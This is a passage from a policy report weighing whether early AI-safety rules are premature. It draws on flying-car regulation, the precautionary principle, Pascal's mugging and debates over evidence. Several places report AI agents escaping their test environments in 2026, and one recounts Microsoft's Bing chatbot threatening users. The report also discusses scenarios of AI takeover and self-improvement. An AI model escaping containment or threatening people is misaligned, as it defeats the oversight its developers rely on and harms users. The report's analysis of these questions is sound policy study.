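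LeCun, who has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, is no more worried than he was. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said AI agents had escaped their test environments that summer because the environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and called such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, engineers already know enough to set some safety requirements for AI agents. LeCun could consistently support those requirements and still consider rules about a machine takeover premature.

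LeCun has also begun to use the jet comparison differently. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026) reports that, at an event in Seoul in October 2026, he argued that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided people set appropriate safety standards. He now treats standards as a condition of safety, whereas his earlier comparison suggested that it was too soon to discuss them.

Ng now talks more about motives than about how far off the danger is. In a 2026 newsletter, *Seedance Makes a Splash*, he writes that leading AI companies gain from science-fiction stories about AI taking over, because these make their products sound powerful. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarizes an August interview in which he accused a handful of leading AI companies of exaggerating the risks to get regulation that protects their position. But in an earlier letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*,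 Ng wrote that people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance carry more weight. By that standard, the Mars comparison deserves more attention than the accusation, since a company can profit from a true warning.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, takes a milder view. In an October interview with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term but said society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things. He objects when such talk becomes "the dominant discourse". His view is compatible with a few people planning for superintelligence, as long as everyone else can work on other things.

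### The rules that came before the flying cars

"Flying car" can mean a vehicle that drives on roads and flies, which engineers call a roadable aircraft. It can also mean a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries a few passengers over city traffic. Most recent projects are air taxis of this second kind. *“Flying Cars” Aren’t Cars. (And They Might Not Fly)*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that air taxis are closer to helicopters than to cars.

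Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, describes a flying car prototype from as early as 1935 in *How the FAA Is Keeping Flying Cars in Science Fiction* (2024), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market nonprofit. The prototype was a Pitcairn autogiro, an aircraft held up by an unpowered rotor. It landed almost vertically on the National Mall in Washington and then drove down the street to the Bureau of Air Commerce.

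By 2018 companies were working on more than 50 flying-car concepts, but none offered a commercial service. That year the Congressional Research Service's *Flying Cars and Drones Pose Policy Challenges* listed the questions Congress would have to face if one did:

- Ordinary radar and two-way radio would probably not work for controlling many low-flying aircraft in a dense city, and an aircraft without a pilot couldn't follow a controller's instructions anyway.
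- Nobody had settled who would pay if an aircraft fell on someone.
- Landowners might or might not have a right to stop aircraft from flying low over their property.
- Cities might want to decide where air taxis could pick people up, although the federal government controls the airspace.

This is the sort of early thinking that the second version of the comparison recommends. It cost little and forbade nothing.

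Binding rules followed in 2019, when the European Union's aviation regulator published a "special condition", a set of technical requirements for small vertical take-off aircraft that did not fit its existing categories. It requires aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over cities to be able to keep flying and land safely after a serious failure. In 2020, New Hampshire passed a law that let roadable aircraft drive on its public roads, though not take off from them.

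The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its main rule for "powered-lift" aircraft, which combine features of helicopters and airplanes, in October 2024. FAA (2024) describes them as the first completely new category of civil aircraft since the 1940s. According to MundoGEO's *FAA publishes final rule for pilots and instructors to fly eVTOL* (2024), the agency had already concluded that it could certify the aircraft themselves under existing regulations. It still needed new rules for training and qualifying pilots.

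The FAA avoided some of the usual faults of early regulation. The special provisions in the FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024) last ten years, so officials will have to reconsider them once they know more. Flying's *FAA Finalizes Rules for Powered-Lift Aircraft* reports that the agency adopted more flexible requirements, such as helicopter fuel reserves, after companies commented on the draft. The agency also postponed rules for aircraft without pilots, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA issues final rule for pilot training and certification of powered-lift aircraft*.

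The aircraft have been slower to arrive than the rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA creates America's first new aircraft category since the 1940s* (2024) reported that three American companies, Joby, Archer and Beta, were aiming for certification and commercial flights in 2025. In July 2026 Joby still promised commercial flights by the end of the year, but Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported that it had work to finish before its official certification flights could begin. In November, AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reported another delay. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported that by December the FAA had not certified the design of any electric air taxi.

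Some flying cars are already flying. AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026) reports that the two companies made the first Florida flights of a federal pilot program in October 2026. Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reports that in November two companies carried passengers in those states under a special certificate for market surveys. The companies have yet to start a regular paid service.

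Governments did write rules for flying cars before anyone could buy a ticket, and the result was not absurd. It is harder to tell whether the rules helped. Aviation law already forbids companies to carry paying passengers without an approved aircraft and a qualified pilot, so a new rule for a new kind of aircraft mostly creates a way to get permission. Without the 2024 rule, a company with a finished air taxi would have had no practical way to qualify pilots for it. New Hampshire's law also granted permission.

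A critic can reply that passengers might already be flying if companies didn't have to prove so much before getting permission. China's regulator approved a pilotless two-seat air taxi in 2023, which gives this view a little support. But that aircraft is smaller than Joby's and has a much shorter range, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the American delay comes from the regulator and how much from the difficulty of building the aircraft.

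In most countries, by contrast, a company can release most AI models without asking permission, so a new rule usually takes away a freedom. Planners therefore can't cite the powered-lift rule as evidence that early regulation would help AI companies. But if a government required licenses for advanced AI, companies would soon want clear early rules for getting them.

### Why flying cars never became common

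Some critics argue that regulation kept flying cars from becoming common. J. Storrs Hall makes the best-known version of this argument in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, applies Hall's argument to AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). Companies usually make a product better and cheaper by building it repeatedly and learning from their mistakes, a process called the learning curve. Hall says "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for advanced aviation, nuclear power, and nanotechnology.

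According to Tabarrok, American manufacturers shipped fewer than 4,000 small aircraft in 1950 but 18,000 in 1979. A basic Cessna cost about $20,000 in 1980, or around $80,000 in today's money. Production then collapsed. Tabarrok blames the cost of training pilots, maintenance rules and lawsuits, which raised manufacturers' insurance premiums from $24 million to $210 million within a few years.

Tabarrok mainly blames the timing of enforcement. A carmaker can sell a new design without government approval, and faces recalls and fines if it breaks the safety rules. An aircraft maker has to get approval first, which can take more than a decade. Requiring approval also makes officials cautious, because people blame them if an aircraft they approved turns out to be dangerous. Tabarrok would keep all the safety standards but enforce them after sale, as with cars.

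The dates don't fit this explanation well. The United States has required approval of aircraft designs since the 1920s, so production grew more than fourfold under the system that Tabarrok considers the main cause of the decline. Lawsuits fit the dates better. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine aircraft in 1986 and started again after Congress limited manufacturers' liability for older aircraft in 1994, although sales never returned to their 1979 level. The essay also cites a requirement of 1,500 training hours, but that applies to airline pilots, while flying a small plane privately requires a minimum of 40.

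Moulton Taylor designed the Aerocar, a small plane with detachable wings. Tabarrok cites a Ford study that estimated sales of 25,000 a year. The government approved the Aerocar in 1956, and a manufacturer agreed to produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers. He found about half that number, and only six were built. Regulation may have raised the price, but it didn't keep the Aerocar off the market.

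Flying cars stayed rare for plenty of other reasons. Wiley's article calls the biggest obstacles technological and operational. The parts that make a car safe on the road add weight and make it worse at flying, and most people won't pay for a pilot's license. According to the article, a ride in something like a helicopter would cost about as much as chartering one. Hovering takes a great deal of power, and batteries store far less energy per pound than gasoline. Neighbors would object to the noise. If the engine fails, an aircraft has to land safely, while a car can stop at the side of the road.

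Tabarrok accepts that congestion, energy prices and the skill needed to fly are real constraints, but doubts that they can explain such a large fall in production. His point is fair for small planes but less convincing for flying cars, which never sold well even when small planes did. Since most countries also require approval before an aircraft can carry passengers, there is no good example of a country that left flying cars unregulated.

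On this evidence, regulation and lawsuits probably made small aircraft rarer and more expensive, but flying cars would have been a niche product anyway. Hall's argument is also awkward for critics who want governments to wait for evidence, because aviation rules mostly responded to real aircraft and crashes. If those rules did as much damage as Hall believes, waiting for harm before regulating doesn't guarantee good rules.

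### How far AI resembles a flying car

The comparison is hard to apply because advanced AI has partly arrived. AI agents exist, and in 2026 some escaped from tests, so a rule about containing them would be like a rule for air taxis. Superintelligence has no prototype. The FAA could define a powered-lift aircraft by how it takes off and flies, but Kaplan argues in Persuasion that no clear test distinguishes current AI from superintelligence. He concludes that a ban on superintelligence would have to stop all related research.

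California's SB 1047 bill would have regulated AI models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist", according to an official analysis quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The drafters defined these models by the computing power and money spent on training them, which officials can measure. But those are only rough signs of danger, since a more efficient method could produce an equally capable model below the threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

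A bigger difference is how far a failure can spread. An air taxi crash harms the people on board and perhaps some people below. A design fault can affect every aircraft of the same type, but regulators can ground them, as regulators around the world did after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Grounding them worked because every airplane has to land. An AI system that had copied itself onto other people's computers might be much harder to recall.

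LeCun answered in 2023 that an AI runs in a data center with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Failures so far have been limited, which supports him. But his answer assumes that developers will notice the danger in time and that all of them will stop, including those who fear a rival won't.

If a failure could be global and permanent, nobody could learn from it the way investigators learned from the Comet crashes. Zuckerberg's argument would then fail by its own logic. Building planes first and dealing with safety later was tolerable because each crash killed a limited number of people. If the first crash might have killed everyone, it would have been reckless to build a plane without a strong reason to think it would stay in the air.

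Even Thierer, who usually wants to let people experiment, accepts strict precaution for harms that are, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. He also insists that whoever wants a restriction must show the risk with proper analysis. Critics and planners could both accept this and still disagree about superintelligence, because they disagree about whether such an analysis exists.

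The first nuclear test may be a closer comparison than the first airplane. Physicists in the 1940s considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trial and error, so they did the calculations and concluded that it wouldn't. They could do this because they understood the relevant physics well. Nobody has equations of that kind for superintelligence, but the comparison still shows that people sometimes have to study a danger before the machine that poses it exists.

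AI also spreads faster. An air taxi company has to build each aircraft, find a pilot and arrange somewhere to land, so a regulator who acted late would probably face only a small fleet. An AI company can offer a new model to customers around the world in a day. High costs kept flying cars rare, but critics can't count on high costs to keep AI rare, because many customers already pay for it, as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

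Building the most advanced systems is slower and more visible, because it takes large data centers and scarce chips. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that this makes a ban enforceable for now, since one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and satellites can spot the data centers. Kaplan replies that data centers also stream films and process shopping orders, so a satellite picture doesn't reveal what one is for. Miotti adds that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence possible with so few resources that nobody could monitor it. If Miotti is right about this trend, early rules for AI would be easier to enforce than late ones. A city that regulates air taxis late doesn't have this problem, because the aircraft remain easy to see.

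The last difference is that a flying car can't design a better flying car, whereas AI already helps build AI. Kaplan agrees that AI systems could improve themselves step by step, but argues that such processes always reach a limit. He gives the example of a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. A programmer might cut this to one second and then to a tenth, but the browser can never fetch a page before someone asks for it.

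That shows there is a limit but not where it is. Kaplan's browser becomes a hundred times faster before problems appear, and a hundredfold improvement in AI research would be enough to surprise a government. LeCun objects that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly surpass everyone. But in Seoul he exempted mathematics and software, two of the skills AI researchers use most, from his claim that current AI only reproduces what people already know. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence of acceleration, though far from proof that it will continue.

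### Choosing examples after the fact

People cite many technologies, including flying cars, to argue that fears about AI are exaggerated. In a 2023 public debate, LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. The argument seems to be that people usually overestimate the risks of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

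This argument suffers from **survivorship bias**, the mistake of treating cases that passed some selection as representative of all cases. Writing, printing and trains are on LeCun's list because they turned out to be reasonably safe. The list omits passenger airships, which people were right to warn about, some food additives that turned out to cause cancer, and some pesticides that seriously harmed people and wildlife. It therefore shows only that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe. Applying it to AI requires already knowing that AI is safe, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

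Defenders could reply that a new technology will probably turn out well because most do. That may be true, but a list of famous mistaken warnings doesn't establish it. Someone would have to collect warnings before knowing how they turned out, then count how many were right. Planners make the same mistake when they cite only technologies that went badly, such as airships and pesticides.

Even a fair count of safe technologies would be subject to the preparedness paradox. Jet travel is safe today partly because governments license pilots, test designs and investigate crashes, so its safety record can't show that AI would become equally safe without similar work.

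## Does planning for imagined dangers license fear without evidence

People who call planning for AI catastrophe fearmongering may mean that planners treat any possible danger as a reason to plan, which would let them justify anything. Or they may mean that frightening stories make people overreact, or that governments are acting on harms nobody has observed. These complaints need separate answers, because people can be unreasonably afraid of a real danger, and a logical scenario may have no evidence behind it.

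### If possibility is enough

If a danger only has to be possible to justify precautions, every danger justifies them, including opposite ones. Some official versions of the precautionary principle come close to this. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities should not go ahead when their potential harmful effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, drawn up at a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, scientists and officials, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The 1992 Rio Declaration is weaker. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

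The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle can't guide anyone, because every option carries some risk. A government that applied them consistently could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating. Requiring long testing of new drugs protects people from unsafe ones, but some patients die waiting for drugs that work. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When US officials considered a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from five to 112, at a cost of more than $200 million. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost could force some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells that contained even more arsenic.

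The same problem arises with AI. Building it and banning it could both conceivably lead to catastrophe, so a government can't choose between them based on possibility alone.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on something new, so they give more weight to a harm from a technology than to a cure that nobody develops. They also tend to assume nature is benign and to forget that regulation has side effects.

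Sunstein doesn't object to every kind of precaution. He calls weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible and says governments should match their response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Most of what this report calls preparation needs only the weakest of this evidence, while a ban on superintelligence needs the strongest.

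### Pascal's mugging

A planner can avoid Sunstein's paralysis by multiplying each harm by its probability and comparing the results. This method works for ordinary risks but leads to strange conclusions when the stakes are enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a story that Balfour retells in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that betting on God's existence was prudent, to hand over his wallet in return for an astronomically large reward.

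In **Pascal's mugging**, a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss outweighs everything else. Suppose a mugger promises Pascal 100 trillion coins in return for a wallet holding 10, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The offer is worth 100 coins on average, so Pascal should pay. If Pascal is more skeptical, the mugger can promise more. In Balfour's version, the mugger exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

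In *Rules for Robots*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel accuses some advocates of AI regulation of arguing that reducing even the remotest chance of extinction is worth any cost, which leaves nothing to debate. He would set the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask advocates to show empirically that the problem exists and that their solution would work. If they can, he accepts that heavy spending may be justified. He would also accept legal limits on AI software likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens.

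Asking for evidence that a remedy works is reasonable, but nobody can fully prove that a measure prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. Broughel's preference for waiting also depends on a forecast, that early signs will appear before an AI apocalypse.

Broughel also offers a table of eight cases, which vary in how dangerous advanced AI is and how feasible the solutions are. "Resilience", which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm, is best in four of them, and prevention is never clearly best. He concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting the cases treats them as equally likely and equally important, so anyone could reverse the result by dividing the dangerous cases more finely.

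Defenders reply that the case for reducing AI risk doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry in the EA Forum's encyclopedia of effective altruism, describes the case as much like more mundane arguments. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, points out that people vote and campaign even though one person is extremely unlikely to change the result, and few consider them victims of a mugging. This is a good answer to the objection that one researcher's efforts are too unlikely to matter. But it doesn't show how likely extinction is, whereas a voter can estimate the odds from past elections.

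The break-even test shows when the accusation is fair. If the probability of harm is 10 percent, a cheap measure can be worthwhile even when the harm is fairly ordinary. If it is one in a billion, the case depends almost entirely on how large the planner says the harm would be. So the accusation is fair against someone who would ban AI over a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but not against someone who puts the chance at 5 percent, though that person still has to defend the figure.

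Planners could ignore any danger below some minimum probability, but an EA Forum post notes that the cutoff would be arbitrary, and that whether a danger falls below it can depend on how the danger is described. For example, a 1-in-100 chance per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Planners can avoid the second problem by first fixing a period, such as the twenty years a plan will run, and estimating the total risk over that period.

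A lower probability cutoff for worse harms also seems sensible. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks well-qualified people often forget this when they discuss AI. His rule suits aircraft and power stations. Without some lower limit on probability, though, anyone who follows it will have to act on any threat, however unlikely, if the claimed harm is large enough, as in Pascal's mugging.

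### Tests for admitting a scenario

Planners can answer most of the logical complaint by refusing to consider a scenario until it meets some conditions. Four seem reasonable:

- Someone can state a mechanism, a series of steps by which the harm would come about.
- People have observed precursors, such as a smaller version of the harm or some of the steps.
- The probability over the life of the plan isn't negligible, even if nobody can estimate it closely.
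- No opposite scenario has equally good support.

The last condition deals with the mugger, because Pascal has no more reason to believe that a stranger will reward him for paying than that another will reward him for refusing. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* suggests a similar plausibility threshold. It contrasts AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

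| Scenario | Mechanism | Precursors | Probability | Equally supported opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's mugger pays up | None | None | Negligible | Yes |
| A collider destroys the Earth | Stated, but at odds with the evidence | None | Negligible | No |
| An AI agent escapes from a test | Stated | Yes | It has happened | No |
| AI takes over a country | Partly stated | Some of the steps | Disputed | Depends on the response |

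The collider scenario fails because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. AI takeover is harder to judge because some of the steps have happened, including escapes from tests, but no AI has tried to govern anything. People who disagree about AI will probably disagree about whether that is enough evidence, but they will be arguing about something specific.

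The tests can also exclude real dangers. Nielsen points out that people can't describe what only a superhuman intelligence would discover, so the most worrying scenarios may fail the first test. Planners who use these tests therefore accept some missed warnings in return for fewer false alarms. They can partly make up for the missed warnings with measures that don't depend on a particular mechanism, such as hiring officials who understand AI.

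Whether a scenario passes the last test depends on what the government plans to do about it. It is easy to describe a believable future in which a ban on advanced AI leads to disaster because a rival country ignores the ban, but much harder to describe one in which incident reports lead to disaster. The same scenario may therefore justify monitoring but not a ban.

### How fear affects judgment

Experiments support the complaint about fear. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes one that Rottenstreich and Hsee published in 2001. Participants imagined being in a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For a $20 penalty, people would pay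 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance as a 1 percent chance.

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered about $7, roughly 70 times that amount.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked students at Harvard Law School what they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the question mentioned cancer without describing it, the average offer was $241 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 for a risk of 1 in a million. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $211. An earlier version of the experiment at the University of Chicago produced a similar pattern. The Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each, and nobody paid real money, so this is weak evidence by itself.

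Blame has a similar effect. In research that Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite, people found nuclear waste much more threatening than radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements, even when the risk was identical. Outrage affected how threatened people felt about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Talking about an unlikely danger can also worry people more, even if most of the talk is reassuring.

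Superintelligence has both features, since it is easy to picture from films and identifiable companies would be to blame. That is a good reason to expect some people to neglect its probability. But in these experiments the researchers told participants the probability, and nobody can tell people the probability of an AI catastrophe. The experiments suggest that frightened people would react in much the same way to a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe as to a 10 percent chance, but they give no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

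They also don't show that people always overreact. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add in a footnote that people who neglect probability will do too little to reduce a very likely danger, because they think it will happen anyway.

### Technopanics

Adam Thierer uses the word **technopanic** for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply it to the wave of alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT. They argue that news outlets competed to publish the most outlandish claims, and that existential risk crowded out other problems. They list some signs that a writer has caught the panic:

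- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*
- calls for sweeping controls, perhaps including surveillance or military force
- no mention of what those controls would cost

The critics' clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Time* in 2023, he called for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Critics have continued to make the charge of fear without evidence since then. In September 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, says that new technologies regularly provoke "wonder, then fear, then legislation".

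The idea of a technopanic is less useful for deciding whether a fear is justified. Thierer's definition would also cover an intense response to a real danger. Treating calls for sweeping controls as a symptom assumes that such controls are unreasonable, which is what the two sides disagree about. The last sign, recommending a policy without considering its costs, is the most useful because it identifies an incomplete argument. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI have argued calmly. They collect extreme statements but don't measure how common they are.

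Fear has also had less influence on policy than the word "panic" suggests. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Both happened less than two years after the alarm of 2023, which is evidence that frightening stories do not reliably lead to strict rules.

### Complacency

Researchers have also documented complacency. In insurance experiments, Gary McClelland and colleagues found in 1993 that people tend to treat an unlikely danger as zero risk when its probability is below some level, and pay little or nothing for cover. Above that level, they tend to pay far more than the cover is worth.

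In another study, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (one in four million) per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 percent.

Governments can also be too slow to act on real dangers. Even Sunstein, while attacking the precautionary principle, praises a collection of case studies in which officials responded too late to dangers such as asbestos and sulfur dioxide. The AI forecasts that Todd reviewed mostly underestimated how fast the technology would improve.

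It is hard to say which mistake is more common, because writers on both sides usually pick their cases after learning how they turned out. The experiments suggest that people overreact to dangers they can easily picture and ignore those that seem too unlikely to think about. AI catastrophe could produce either reaction, depending on whether someone has just watched a film about it or has never considered it seriously.

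A fear may be correct even if the person who holds it reasoned badly. Planners can reduce the influence of fear by estimating how likely a danger is before anyone writes a vivid story about it. Critics who say the planners are frightened still have to explain what is wrong with the estimate.

### The demand for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such an estimate has no sound basis. A forecaster is **calibrated** if events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, and people can check this only over many forecasts. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor write of a catastrophe caused by human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They conclude that policymakers should avoid basing commitments on speculative estimates.

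Critics are right that the data is missing, but it is missing for low estimates too. Someone who says the chance of catastrophe is negligible has no better record to support that estimate than someone who says it is 10 percent. The lack of data is therefore a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it does little to justify acting as if the chance were zero.

The demand for evidence was important in the dispute over SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. When he vetoed the bill in September 2024, Newsom wrote that California's approach had to follow "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

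But Newsom agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought the available evidence didn't justify that particular bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The economists' letter

Economists had a similar argument in July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and three colleagues published a short statement, *We Must Act Now*, with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signatories said AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand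 this and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. In a podcast for the libertarian Cato Institute later that month, he said AI had not yet had a big effect on employment or productivity statistics, and pointed out that US unemployment was only 4.1 percent. He also said nobody had identified a market failure, meaning a reason companies and customers would produce a bad result if left alone. He said governments could respond to problems "in real time if and when they occur".

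FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), by Mani Basharzad, takes the same position further. Basharzad complains that the signatories qualified every prediction with "could", and wants governments to do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

The data are less reassuring than Cochrane suggests. His interviewer, Ryan Bourne, mentioned Stanford research that found an apparent decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) also reported figures showing exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the overall labor market looked stable. Cochrane replied to Bourne that graduates' prospects rise and fall and that many students are poorly prepared for technical work. Basharzad cites an economist who finds that entry-level jobs are growing fastest at firms that adopt AI aggressively. That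 doesn't settle the question either, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI.

Cochrane's advice to wait is still fairly reasonable for jobs, because unemployment rises over months, governments measure it often, and they can help people who have lost work. Sarma and colleagues also thought governments could wait for visible effects before adjusting employment programs. The main counterargument is that change may come too quickly for governments to wait. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), says there that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

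Cochrane's advice is much less convincing for catastrophes, which he hardly discusses. People can't respond in real time to something that kills them. A market failure is also easier to identify with catastrophes, because a company that releases a dangerous system keeps the profits but doesn't bear all of the harm to strangers. This is the standard economic reason for regulating pollution.

Some people refused to sign because the statement was vague. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, wanted to know exactly what the actions were. Otherwise, he warned, a politician can agree that something must be done and then present any proposal as the answer. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a post on the Geekway blog, keeps most of the statement but replaces the part about steering AI with a call to build "the capabilities needed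 to respond quickly". In this report's terms, the change is from possible restriction to preparation.

prof serious reaches nearly the same view from experience as an engineer. Engineers work under standards and laws, some with criminal penalties, and prof serious is comfortable with that. Such rules prevent failures that have "a credible technical basis". The objection is to rules that rest on conjecture about what a technology might one day do. This is close to the test of a stated mechanism.

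### How a demand for evidence can go wrong

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but think people can set the standard so high that they never act or learn anything. They compare recent statements about AI with older ones from industries that wanted to avoid regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Both statements closely resemble the congressional letter against SB 1047.

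By 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before. The tobacco comparison therefore shows that an industry can keep asking for evidence that already exists, but it doesn't show that governments should act before there is any. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings were correct, while Cochrane's examples, such as the "population bomb", are fears that he thinks never came true.

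Casper and colleagues also mention the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful missions had made people overconfident. But engineers had already found damage to the seals that later failed, and managers discounted this precursor even though some of the engineers argued against the launch.

The ozone layer is a better parallel for AI because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. In 1974 two chemists worked out that gases used in spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most such spray cans in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. But the chemists could explain the mechanism and test parts of it in a laboratory, and no one can do that for a machine takeover.

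Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the companies regulation would affect produce and own some of the most important evidence. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court.

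Much academic research has ties to the industry too. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of computer science faculty had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. Another study, of 100 influential machine-learning papers, found that their authors wrote far more about performance than about user rights or ethics. Casper and colleagues also complain that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy left out business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Its authors later added a general note about unlisted affiliations.

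These ties don't make the research wrong, and Cochrane, like Ng, thinks AI companies can also have selfish reasons to support regulation. But critics who want to wait for evidence should care about where it will come from, because a lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety if companies don't have to report them.

To deal with this, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may build from rules about how they go about it. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may build. They think it is a reason to adopt the other kind sooner, because such rules can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including:

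- registration of the most advanced models
- risk assessments by independent experts
- reports on serious incidents
- protection for whistleblowers

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place, while the United States had only one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded policymakers. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that policymakers would read the reports calmly, and people who worry about panics doubt that they would. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to call the cost of registration negligible, since they don't estimate it.

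Their argument fits surprisingly well with prof serious's warning that restrictions can preserve the uncertainty that prompted them. A rule that permits experiments but requires companies to report the results would avoid that problem. The observatory that prof serious proposes would probably need such a rule, because companies have little reason to volunteer bad news.

### When feared harms become testable

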